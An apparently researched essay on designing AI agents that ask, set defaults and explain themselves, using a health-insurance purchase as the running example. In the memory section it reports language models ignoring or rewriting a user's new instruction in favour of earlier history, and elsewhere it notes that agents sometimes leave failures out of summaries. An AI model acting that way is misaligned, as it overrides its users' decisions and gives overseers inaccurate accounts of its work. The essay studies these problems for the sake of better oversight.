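With these numbers, the program should do nothing when p is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 78%, and act when it is above 78%. At 50%, asking is worth 0.75, doing nothing 0.65 and acting 0.5. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher p before it opens one. Someone in a hurry loses more by not getting help they want, so the program should act at a lower p. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds.

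Horvitz added a fourth option, doing less but getting it right. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. An insurance agent that can't determine which of two plans a buyer would prefer could present both.

LookOut's task was easier than a purchasing agent's, though. Its mistakes wasted a few seconds of the user's time, and it asked people only what they wanted, which they already knew. An agent that asks "Buy this plan?" also relies on the buyer to notice if the plan is wrong.

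### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule can take that into account. It is an illustration and not an established formula. An agent should ask before acting when:

p · L · (1 − m) > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, m is the share of wrong proposals that the person would approve anyway, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose the plan an agent is about to buy has a 2% chance of leaving out the buyer's doctor, which would cost the buyer $500, and answering a question takes $1 worth of the buyer's time. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500 = $10. If buyers approve 30% of wrong purchases, asking saves $10 × 0.7 = $7, well above its cost. If they approve 95%, asking saves only 50 cents and isn't worth the interruption. Asking breaks even when m is 0.9.

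Asking more often can raise m. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Suppose the purchase has twenty steps, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake could cost $500 on one step and $5 on each of the others. An agent that asks only about the expensive step, with m at 0.3, saves an expected $7 at a cost of $1. If it asks about all twenty and m rises to 0.95, it saves about 60 cents at a cost of $20. The nineteen extra questions save only about 10 cents themselves, and they reduce the saving from the question about the expensive step from $7 to 50 cents.

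An approval rate isn't enough to calculate m, the share of wrong proposals that users approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, but this doesn't establish that they are fatigued. If only 2% of the proposed actions are wrong, the 7% that users reject could include all of the wrong ones, making m 0, or none of them, making m 1. To measure m, a company would have to know which proposals were wrong, for instance by planting some, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so planted errors should be rare and the company should reveal each one straight afterwards.

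Missing information can also make m high, even when the buyer isn't tired. A buyer shown only a plan's name and price can't tell whether it covers their doctor. Adding the line "Your doctor is not in this plan's directory" would help far more than asking twice. If the buyer has no way of knowing the answer, the agent should check with the doctor's office instead.

The rule ignores that people can also spoil good proposals. In the example, 98% of the agent's proposals are right. If asking leads buyers to replace 1% of those with a plan that costs them $500, the expected damage is 0.98 × 0.01 × $500 = $4.90, which cancels most of the $7. At 2%, the expected damage is $9.80, so asking does more harm than good.

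More fundamentally, the rule leaves out choices that people want to make for their own sake. When a buyer could reasonably prefer either a low premium or a low deductible, neither is an error, so p is zero and the agent never asks under the rule. Yet this choice depends most on the buyer's values, and participants in the shapes experiment gave up money to keep making far less meaningful choices. An agent should therefore also ask when its next step depends on a preference the person would care about and hasn't expressed. "You decide" should be one of the answers, since some people would rather not choose.

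### Steps, plans, limits and reviews

People can exercise control by approving each step, approving a plan, setting limits in advance or reviewing the work afterwards. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested the first two. They gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. An agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

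Overall, involvement made no significant difference to how many tasks ended correctly:

| | Agent carries out the steps alone | Person approves each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's plan stands** | 54% | 53% |
| **Person can edit the plan** | 47% | 56% |

The averages hide the fact that user involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For the trip to Japan, the agent's plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, approving each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, though more than three-quarters of those who approved each step still ended up with a wrong result after having the chance to prevent it. For setting an alarm, the agent's plan was perfect and some people made it worse. Success fell from 95% with no involvement to 75% among those who could edit only the plan.

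A currency task shows how easily people accept a bad plan. The task required two transactions, but the agent's plan combined them into one step, so the agent carried out only one transaction. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan. Yet among participants who couldn't edit it, 89% of those with no involvement and 80% of those who approved steps trusted it to give a correct result. If they had been asked to approve the plan and had answered the same way, m would have been between 0.8 and 0.9. Of those who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% got the right result. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

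A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result either. About a third of the 717 cases with top-rated plans still ended wrongly, mostly because the agent got a detail wrong or failed to produce a valid action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan covers only what the agent intends to do, so someone or something still has to check what it did.

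The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. A better agent would make fewer mistakes for people to catch, so their changes would be more likely to spoil a good plan. Its bad plans might also look more convincing. The experiment was too short to show how months of approving what an agent does would affect people, but even in that time, involvement made the work feel more demanding and left participants less confident in it.

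Limits set in advance need less attention. A buyer might tell the agent to stay under $500 a month, keep their current doctor and ask before sharing medical records. The buyer sets these limits once, before the agent has recommended anything, and the agent interrupts only when it can't keep to them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits as a way to save people's attention for decisions that need it. However, people can't foresee everything. A buyer who set a limit of $500 might gladly pay $510 for a plan with a much better hospital, but won't hear about it unless the agent mentions plans that narrowly exceed the limit.

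Software could also infer the limits. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explores a system that predicts which data a user would let an assistant share, including kinds of data the user hasn't been asked about. This could spare people many questions. But correctly predicting that someone would agree isn't the same as getting their agreement, so the approach is better suited to data like a postcode than to sensitive data like a psychiatric history.

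Reviewing work afterwards is the least disruptive option, and it lets people judge related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a sensible unit of work and then show everything it changed. They also recommend checking the agent's summary against the raw record, because agents sometimes leave out failures. But people can only fix what can still be undone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy. An insurance buyer, for example, can usually switch plans until enrollment closes but may then be stuck for a year.

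For most purchases, it makes sense for the person to set limits at the start and for the agent to work within them, report what it did, and stop for approval before anything costly that can't be reversed. When it stops, the agent should offer any available alternatives, because a lone "approve" button encourages people to approve by reflex.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Many users of coding agents move away from approving every step. Claude Code asks for permission by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten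 sessions.

Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by stepping in when something needs correcting. The figures fit that reading and count against the idea that people simply stop paying attention. They don't show that users stepped in at the right moments. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who approves everything automatically also has more work in progress to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the beginners all along.

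The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval. Offering a choice is closer to what an insurance buyer needs, because it leaves the buyer something to decide. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

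### Help that nobody asked for

Interruptions can also lower people's self-regard. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation and getting help, requested or unrequested, from either ChatGPT or a colleague. The workers then rated how much the help threatened their view of themselves, for example whether the helper made them question their competence.

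| Average threat rating | Requested help | Unrequested help |
|---|---|---|
| **From ChatGPT** | 2.37 | 2.70 |
| **From a colleague** | 1.83 | 2.83 |

People felt more threatened by help they hadn't requested and were less willing to accept it. The increase in threat was about a quarter of a standard deviation when the help came from ChatGPT, compared with about 0.8 when it came from a colleague. Not having asked for help seems to bother people considerably more when a colleague offers it than when a chatbot does.

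A second experiment, with 571 workers, compared an AI that offered help and waited for an answer with one that had already drafted the presentation. Workers found both more threatening than help they had requested, with no significant difference between the two. Asking "Would you like me to proceed?" may therefore do little to protect people's pride, but it still matters for control because they can refuse before the AI acts. These experiments asked people to imagine getting help with professional work. Few people take pride in comparing insurance deductibles, so an AI agent's suggestions about insurance probably threaten them less.

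People may welcome automatic help if they arranged it beforehand. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles with a budget of $3 each, which shrank by a cent a second and by five cents for every move the computer made for them. In one version they pressed a button for help. In the other they set a timer in advance, for example to ten seconds, and the computer made a few moves if they left the puzzle untouched for that long. They could stop it at any point. Performance was similar, but people thought better of the AI when they used the timer, even when they ended with little money left.

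With the timer, people did not have to decide to ask, but they still controlled the timing. An insurance agent could do something similar by asking at the outset when the buyer would like to deal with questions, such as Sunday afternoon, and saving the non-urgent ones until then. The alternative is to guess a good time, as LookOut did. Its designers measured how long people looked at an email before opening the calendar, found that the time rose with the length of the message, and delayed the program's offers accordingly. That works for something people do many times a day, but an agent that buys insurance once a year has no such record to learn from.

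### What a handoff should contain

When an agent does stop, the person may not have thought about the task for days. The research on operators suggests what they need in order to take over: the state of the task, the choice that is still open, the options, the deadline, and what happens if they don't answer. Nobody appears to have tested this exact list in a trial. For the insurance purchase, a message sent on January 5 might look like this:

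| Part | What the buyer reads |
|---|---|
| State of the task | The agent compared 80 of 100 plans. It could not check the other 20 because their pages failed to load. Two of the 80 fit your limits best. It has not bought anything. |
| Open choice | Would you rather pay $80 more each month, or risk a larger bill if you need care? |
| Options | Plan A costs $480 a month with a $1,500 deductible. Plan B costs $400 a month with a $7,000 deductible. Both list your doctor. You can also ask to see other plans. |
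| Deadline | Enrollment closes on January 15. Answer by January 12 to leave time for the application. |
| No answer | The agent will buy neither plan, and you will not have marketplace coverage. |

The state of the task includes the failure, so the buyer can have the agent retry the missing 20 plans. It also shows that the agent hasn't spent any money, which someone returning to a half-finished purchase will want to know first.

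The message describes the open choice in terms the buyer can judge. Plan A costs $960 more over the year, and Plan B could leave the buyer paying up to $5,500 more before the insurer starts to contribute. The agent doesn't recommend either plan yet. In the coin-flip trial, the agent usually gave its view before the analysts had formed their own, and they usually adopted it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's, which would be easy here. The buyer can still ask for a recommendation afterwards.

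Ten days' notice gives the buyer time to think, call the doctor's office or talk to their family. Sending the message in November would be even better if the agent has finished by then.

An AI agent should say in advance what will happen if the user doesn't reply, because it can't tell a buyer who is content from one who never opened the message. When a user didn't reply, LookOut waited, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was courteous when the user lost only a calendar entry. An AI agent handling insurance could leave someone uninsured by doing the same, so it should send a reminder before the deadline, through a different channel if possible.

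Sometimes the agent needs the buyer to take over part of the work, not just answer a question. For example, only the buyer may be able to estimate next year's income, or the insurer's payment page may reject the agent. The message should then also link to the unfinished application, show what the agent has already entered and mark what remains. A company can test the message cheaply by giving it to people who have never seen the application and counting how many can finish without starting again.

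## Defaults and what happens when the person does nothing

Someone who never opens the AI agent's message about insurance, shown above, ends up with no plan and no coverage. The company could instead have had the agent buy the cheaper plan or renew last year's. The outcome when the person does nothing is the default, and every system has one, even if its designers never thought about it.

Defaults tend to stick for three reasons, according to Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Suppose a health plan renews every January unless the buyer switches:

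- Effort: keeping the plan takes no work, while switching could take an evening.
- Implied advice: the buyer may assume that nobody would renew a bad plan for them. This matters less if they distrust whoever set the default.
- Reference point: the buyer compares other plans with the one they have, and giving up its low deductible feels worse than gaining an equally valuable feature would feel good.

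### How strong defaults are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out choices (people get the option unless they decline it) with opt-in choices (they get it only if they ask), covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or 0.63 after they accounted for some results coming from the same study or article. For yes-or-no choices, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. This increase is a ΔP in which the action is setting the default, so it measures the designer's control. If nobody rejects an option just because it is preselected, the default determines the choice for about 27 people in every 100.

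The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons found a clear increase, ten found no clear effect, and two found a decrease. Effects were larger for buying products and services, which would include insurance, and smaller for environmental choices.

To find out why, two trained coders rated how strongly each default was likely to work through each of the three reasons. Defaults that looked most like advice had effects about 0.64 standard deviations larger than those that didn't look like advice at all. Looking like the status quo added about 0.31. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much, and it does vary in real systems. Chile, for example, let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* covers a broader set of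 interventions and found the largest effects for those that changed how much effort a choice took.

If implied advice matters this much, an AI agent's first choice may be a particularly strong default, because people use the agent for advice. Time pressure could make it stronger. *The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. People are therefore more likely to accept an agent's choice if the agent presents it on the last evening of enrollment.

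Researchers disagree about how far to trust this kind of evidence. Defaults are one type of nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing options or changing prices much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43. It also found moderate publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. Two replies argued that the bias was much worse. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced the average to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

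Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the estimates in the data are positive. Two of the corrections assume that true effects form a symmetric bell curve, which implies that many studies in which nudges backfired went unpublished. Those studies may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The pool also mixes very different studies, including one in which cafeteria customers ate more when they were served larger portions. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, an average of such different studies is meaningless.

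The dispute matters less for defaults. Szaszi and colleagues exempt them from their scepticism, and the reanalysis that produced 0.04 was inconclusive about whether the group of nudges that includes defaults has an average effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check suggested that large effects were missing from the literature, though such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

Effects may still be smaller in everyday use. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, cites trials by two government nudge units that found an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in studies in academic journals. Both figures are for nudges in general, not defaults specifically. The review also cites research in which telling people about a nudge didn't change how much it influenced them, so a company can't remove a default's influence just by disclosing it.

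### Four defaults in an AI agent

A website's default is often visible, such as a box that is already ticked. An AI agent has at least four, and some never appear on a screen:

- The option it preselects, such as the plan at the top of a shortlist.
- How much it may do unasked, such as switching plans or only suggesting a switch.
- What it remembers, such as a preference the buyer mentioned two years ago.
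- What silence means, such as renewing the plan or letting it lapse.

The agent may accept an option that somebody else preselected. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) notes that agents encounter nudges on ordinary websites during ordinary tasks. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested language models on a game with a preselected basket of prizes and found them too easily swayed by nudges. Newer models may do better. But if an insurer ticks the box for dental cover by default and the agent leaves it ticked, the buyer may mistake the insurer's sales tactic for the agent's advice.

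Designers also differ on what an agent should do without being asked. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes a personal agent that observes its user's behavior, infers what they want and acts on that without waiting for an instruction. The prototype in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) also infers people's goals, but it makes suggestions instead of acting. It once suggested reserving 30 minutes before the user's next assignment for a task involving their parents. If the user ignores a suggestion, nothing happens, whereas an agent that acts on its inferences goes ahead unless the user stops it.

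Chatbot memory is mostly automatic. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, over 95%, in conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They counted an entry as requested only if the user's preceding message contained a phrase such as "remember this" or something close to it, so they may have missed requests worded differently.

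Dash found that 84% of the memory entries were based directly on what users had said. But Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. If a person once asked about a week of headaches, an agent relying on that memory could choose their insurance as if they had chronic migraines.

### When memory overrides a new instruction

A remembered preference works like a default because it stays in effect until the person notices and changes it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines what happens when people change their minds after an AI has learned their preferences.

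In one test, six language models each spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about removing an employee. The executive then reversed course and, for example, asked for an email offering the employee his job back. The models withheld what the executive asked for in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 4 of its 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 complied in all 45. Five of the models also got the same requests without the earlier conversation, and they complied all 130 times.

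In another scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked the model for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 36, the email announced a pause or delay instead.

Yang then tested how people respond to such a switch. In a role-play with a scripted AI, 360 people invested $10,000 in a fictional startup and worked with the AI on a letter recommending it to other investors. Later they decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. Three of the six versions of the AI's response were:

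| What the AI did | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Wrote a letter keeping the investment pending, without pointing out the change | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| First asked whether they wanted its view | 60.7% | 60.7% |

Of the 45 people who sent the switched letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. People who got the switched letter were no more likely than people who got the letter they had asked for to think the AI had tried to change their minds.

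People would probably miss such a change less often than the experiment suggests if it mattered to them. The money was imaginary, and 43% of those who got the correct letter also ended up preferring to keep the investment pending. Yang asked participants about their intentions only after they had sent the letter or held it back, so some may have noticed the change and accepted it. The history came from a single conversation, and Yang didn't test memory stored between conversations.

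Asking first kept every letter faithful to the instruction, but fewer people sent one. That is a bigger drawback than the few moments of attention in the act-or-ask rule. Some of the people who stopped may have had good reason, since 37 of the 61 chose to hear the AI's view. Yang recommends following the current instruction and asking such questions only when the stakes are high enough. An insurance agent could reasonably ask, "Last year you wanted a low deductible. Has that changed?"

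### More control, less skill

Following current instructions serves people well only if they ask for what they really want. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a chess experiment in which many people didn't ask for what they really wanted. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), the researchers recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of online training.

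Everyone played against a program set to their level. At important moments, they got an alert that there was a best move to find. After they moved, the program confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform, a randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while the others improved by 64%. Use of the button rose from about five times a game in the first week to eleven in the last. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made them feel less accomplished. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the performance gap persisted weeks later.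 The harm was smaller for more motivated players, but skilled players were as vulnerable as beginners.

The players with more control over their help therefore gained less skill. But the groups also differed in the kind of help they received, because only the button revealed the answer before a player moved. A yoked group could separate the two effects. Each of its members would see the best move whenever a partner in the button group pressed the button. If they learned as little as their partners, seeing the answers would explain the poor learning, rather than having control. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, citing research that links having someone else complete a step, rather than asking for just enough help to continue, with poorer learning later.

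Even so, the players chose to press the button, and they knew it was bad for their chess. *Investment and Self control*, which models a researcher deciding whether to delegate work to AI, finds that when resisting temptation takes effort, having AI available can leave people worse off even if they don't use it. It also finds that, as economists often assume, an extra option can't hurt people without self-control problems, because they can ignore it.

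The chess researchers conclude that designers should restrict help, for instance by making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or capping the number of requests. That makes sense for a chess tutor, since people use one to get better at chess, but less for an insurance agent, because most buyers want a good plan and don't want to get good at comparing a hundred of them.

It also matters who sets the restriction. When the researchers asked the button group what they would choose for future training, the most popular answer, from 40%, was no tips at all. A player who chooses this limit in advance gives up some control during the game but keeps decision authority over how they train. If the company imposes the same limit, the player may learn just as much but hasn't made that decision. The question was hypothetical, though, and choosing no tips might also have meant losing the alerts, which the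 more successful group had.

Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, argue more generally that AI should serve people's stated long-term aspirations over immediate desires that they often regret. The chess players aspired to improve but wanted to see the next move. In a survey of American users of generative AI, Iyer and colleagues found that people who felt more able to shape its output also reported bigger gains in what they could do. This is a correlation, and getting good results from AI may be what makes people feel more in control.

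A company risks treating an old aspiration as permission to ignore a new instruction, much as Yang's scripted AI did. Aspirations also change. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that people form them slowly, by experimenting, making mistakes and revising how they see themselves. An agent can use a stated aspiration to choose its defaults, such as giving hints before answers, but a clear new instruction should take priority. If the person has asked for help resisting temptation, a short delay is a fair compromise because it gives them time to reconsider and still lets them get the answer.

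### A plan that renews itself

Suppose an AI agent manages a health plan that renews every January unless the buyer objects. This year the premium will rise from $480 to $540 a month. If the buyer does nothing, they will pay $720 more over the year for a plan whose network no longer includes their doctor. There are four main ways to make a default like this less harmful to someone who does nothing.

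The agent could require an active choice, so that the plan continues only if the buyer picks it over the alternatives. This prevents a plan from continuing for years because nobody looked at it. But some buyers won't answer and would lose their insurance, which is worse than having an expensive plan. Constant choosing is also a burden. Someone who spent ten minutes a year on each of 30 policies, subscriptions and permissions would spend five hours in total, and some people would rather not choose at all. Active choice is best kept for a few important decisions that depend on the person's values.

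The buyer could instead set the default in advance with a rule such as "Renew if the premium rises by less than 5% and my doctor stays. Otherwise, show me alternatives." This is the only one of the four remedies that makes the result depend on the buyer's values even if they do nothing in December. But the rule may be out of date by then, for example if the buyer has developed a back problem and now cares more about specialists. Few people will write such rules from scratch. The company will probably offer a form with some boxes already ticked, and many buyers will leave them that way, so the company will still set their default through the form.

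Permissions could expire. The buyer might allow the agent to switch plans only during this enrollment season, and the agent could delete remembered health details after a year unless the buyer confirms them. Expiry protects people from permissions they have forgotten giving. It also creates more requests, which can add to approval fatigue, and a permission can run out just when the agent needs it. When the agent's permission to switch plans expires, the buyer's coverage should continue.

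The agent could also make renewal easy to reverse, for example by letting the buyer undo it with one message until enrollment closes on January 15. People who are happy with their plan would have to do almost nothing. But this helps only those who notice a problem, and most people who received the switched letter in Yang's experiment sent it. A buyer who takes the renewal as advice may also see no reason to undo it.

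These remedies work best together. The agent could apply the buyer's advance rule in November, find that the plan now breaks it, and ask for an active choice while there is plenty of time. If the buyer ignores the question and a reminder, the agent should renew the plan, tell them about the higher premium and the missing doctor, and explain how to switch before the deadline. Renewal is a poor result, but a serious illness without insurance could cost far more than $720.

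For other decisions, the agent should treat silence as a no. If it asks to share the buyer's psychiatric history with a new insurer and gets no reply, it shouldn't share the history, because the buyer can agree later but can't take the information back.

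## Explanations that help a person judge and object

Suppose the buyer choosing between Plan A ($480 a month, $1,500 deductible) and Plan B ($400 a month, $7,000 deductible) asks the agent for a recommendation, and it picks Plan B. An explanation can do four jobs:

- Justify the recommendation: "Plan B has the lowest premium of any plan that includes your doctor."
- Let the buyer check it: a link to the doctor's entry in the insurer's directory.
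- Show what would change it: "If you need more than $2,460 of care next year, Plan A will cost you less."
- Give grounds for overruling it: "This assumes you could pay a $7,000 bill."

The $2,460 follows from Plan B's $960 saving in premiums. The buyer pays for the first $1,500 of care under either plan, and beyond that pays only under Plan B, so the saving is gone once care costs $1,500 + $960. (This ignores the share of bills that many plans charge even after the deductible.)

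An explanation directly supports the buyer's decision authority when it helps them check a recommendation, see what would change it or find grounds to overrule it, because they can use it to reject the plan. A justification may contain useful facts, but it mainly helps the buyer accept the plan. The agent could have justified Plan A just as well, and the analysts in the coin-flip trial mostly repeated whichever arguments their agent had given them.

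### Explanations that win agreement

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. Anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they never read the explanations.

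Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks at which the AI was about as good as they were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

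Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer raised accuracy by about 5%, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's answer. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

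When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to think first. The share who copied the AI's whole decision, including the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant drop. Thinking first didn't fully undo the harm of bad advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% when they had to think first and 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Across all questions, thinking first made almost no difference to accuracy.

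According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence that they disliked thinking first is mixed, though. They found those designs more complex, but their average trust in the system and how much they wanted to use it did not differ significantly. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

### Making it easier to check

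Perhaps people ignore explanations because reading them takes about as much work as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

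Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes but not in small or medium ones. In a small maze, people could find the exit about as easily as check the path. Writing the path out as "left, up, right" didn't help at any size, because people still had to trace it. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance, so people were weighing the effort of checking against the possible gain. In a version that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the AI's wrong answers, although only 15 people tried it.

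The maze is an unusually favourable case because the explanation always contained visible proof of the mistake. If an insurance agent says that Plan B includes the buyer's doctor, the buyer can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is true. A link to the doctor's directory entry serves the same purpose as the highlighted path because it lets the buyer check the claim in seconds.

### Experiments with language models

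Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were right. Some answers came with an explanation, and some came with links to sources. To produce the explanations, the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

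| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with a right answer** | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| **Agreed with a wrong answer** | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| **Would ask a follow-up after a wrong answer** | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

Explanations again increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time. (People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.) The last row matters most for objecting, because follow-up questions can expose mistakes. After a wrong answer with no explanation, 65% would have asked a follow-up question, but an explanation cut this to 28%.

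People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but this result comes from only three questions. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also listed Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

Missing information is harder to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning with planted flaws, and they seldom noticed when a step was missing. Those who overlooked a flaw often still trusted the model highly. This is a problem for an insurance buyer, because an explanation may do the most harm by leaving out a plan or a cost.

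Explanations can also help people judge an AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's answers to LSAT questions with people who also saw explanations written by a language model. With explanations, people agreed with the AI's right answers 89.2% of the time, up from 62.5%, and corrected its wrong answers 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI alone was right on 60% of the questions, so people did better than the AI when they saw explanations and worse when they saw only its answers.

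Readers can test an explanation of an LSAT answer using only the question, but they have to look up a claim about Brazil's population. That difference fits the maze results, but being able to check an explanation can't be all that matters, because explanations made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes on LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study. Those explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have given readers too little to find fault with.

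With language models, explanations therefore still lead people to agree with wrong answers in some tasks, but not in all. The case for making checks easier has held up better. Evidence for making people think first is still mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which withholding a model's direct answer reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve their judgment of when to rely on the model. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, in which questions prompting people to reason about a model's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims.

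### Addressing a likely mistake

An explanation can also start from what the person probably thinks. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI suggested Pilates. Participants given an ordinary explanation read everything in favour of Pilates, while those given a contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training but that Pilates is better for flexibility.

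When participants later chose exercises without the AI, those who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary ones and 32% for those who had never had the AI. They also felt more autonomous than people who saw ordinary explanations. But both groups that saw explanations followed the AI's wrong suggestions 58% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the contrastive explanation was even worse, which made the AI's suggestion look good.

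Another group chose an exercise first, and the AI then explained why its suggestion was better. This group followed the AI's wrong suggestions 59% of the time and felt less autonomous than people who saw the contrast before choosing. Choosing first may not help much if the AI then argues against the person's choice.

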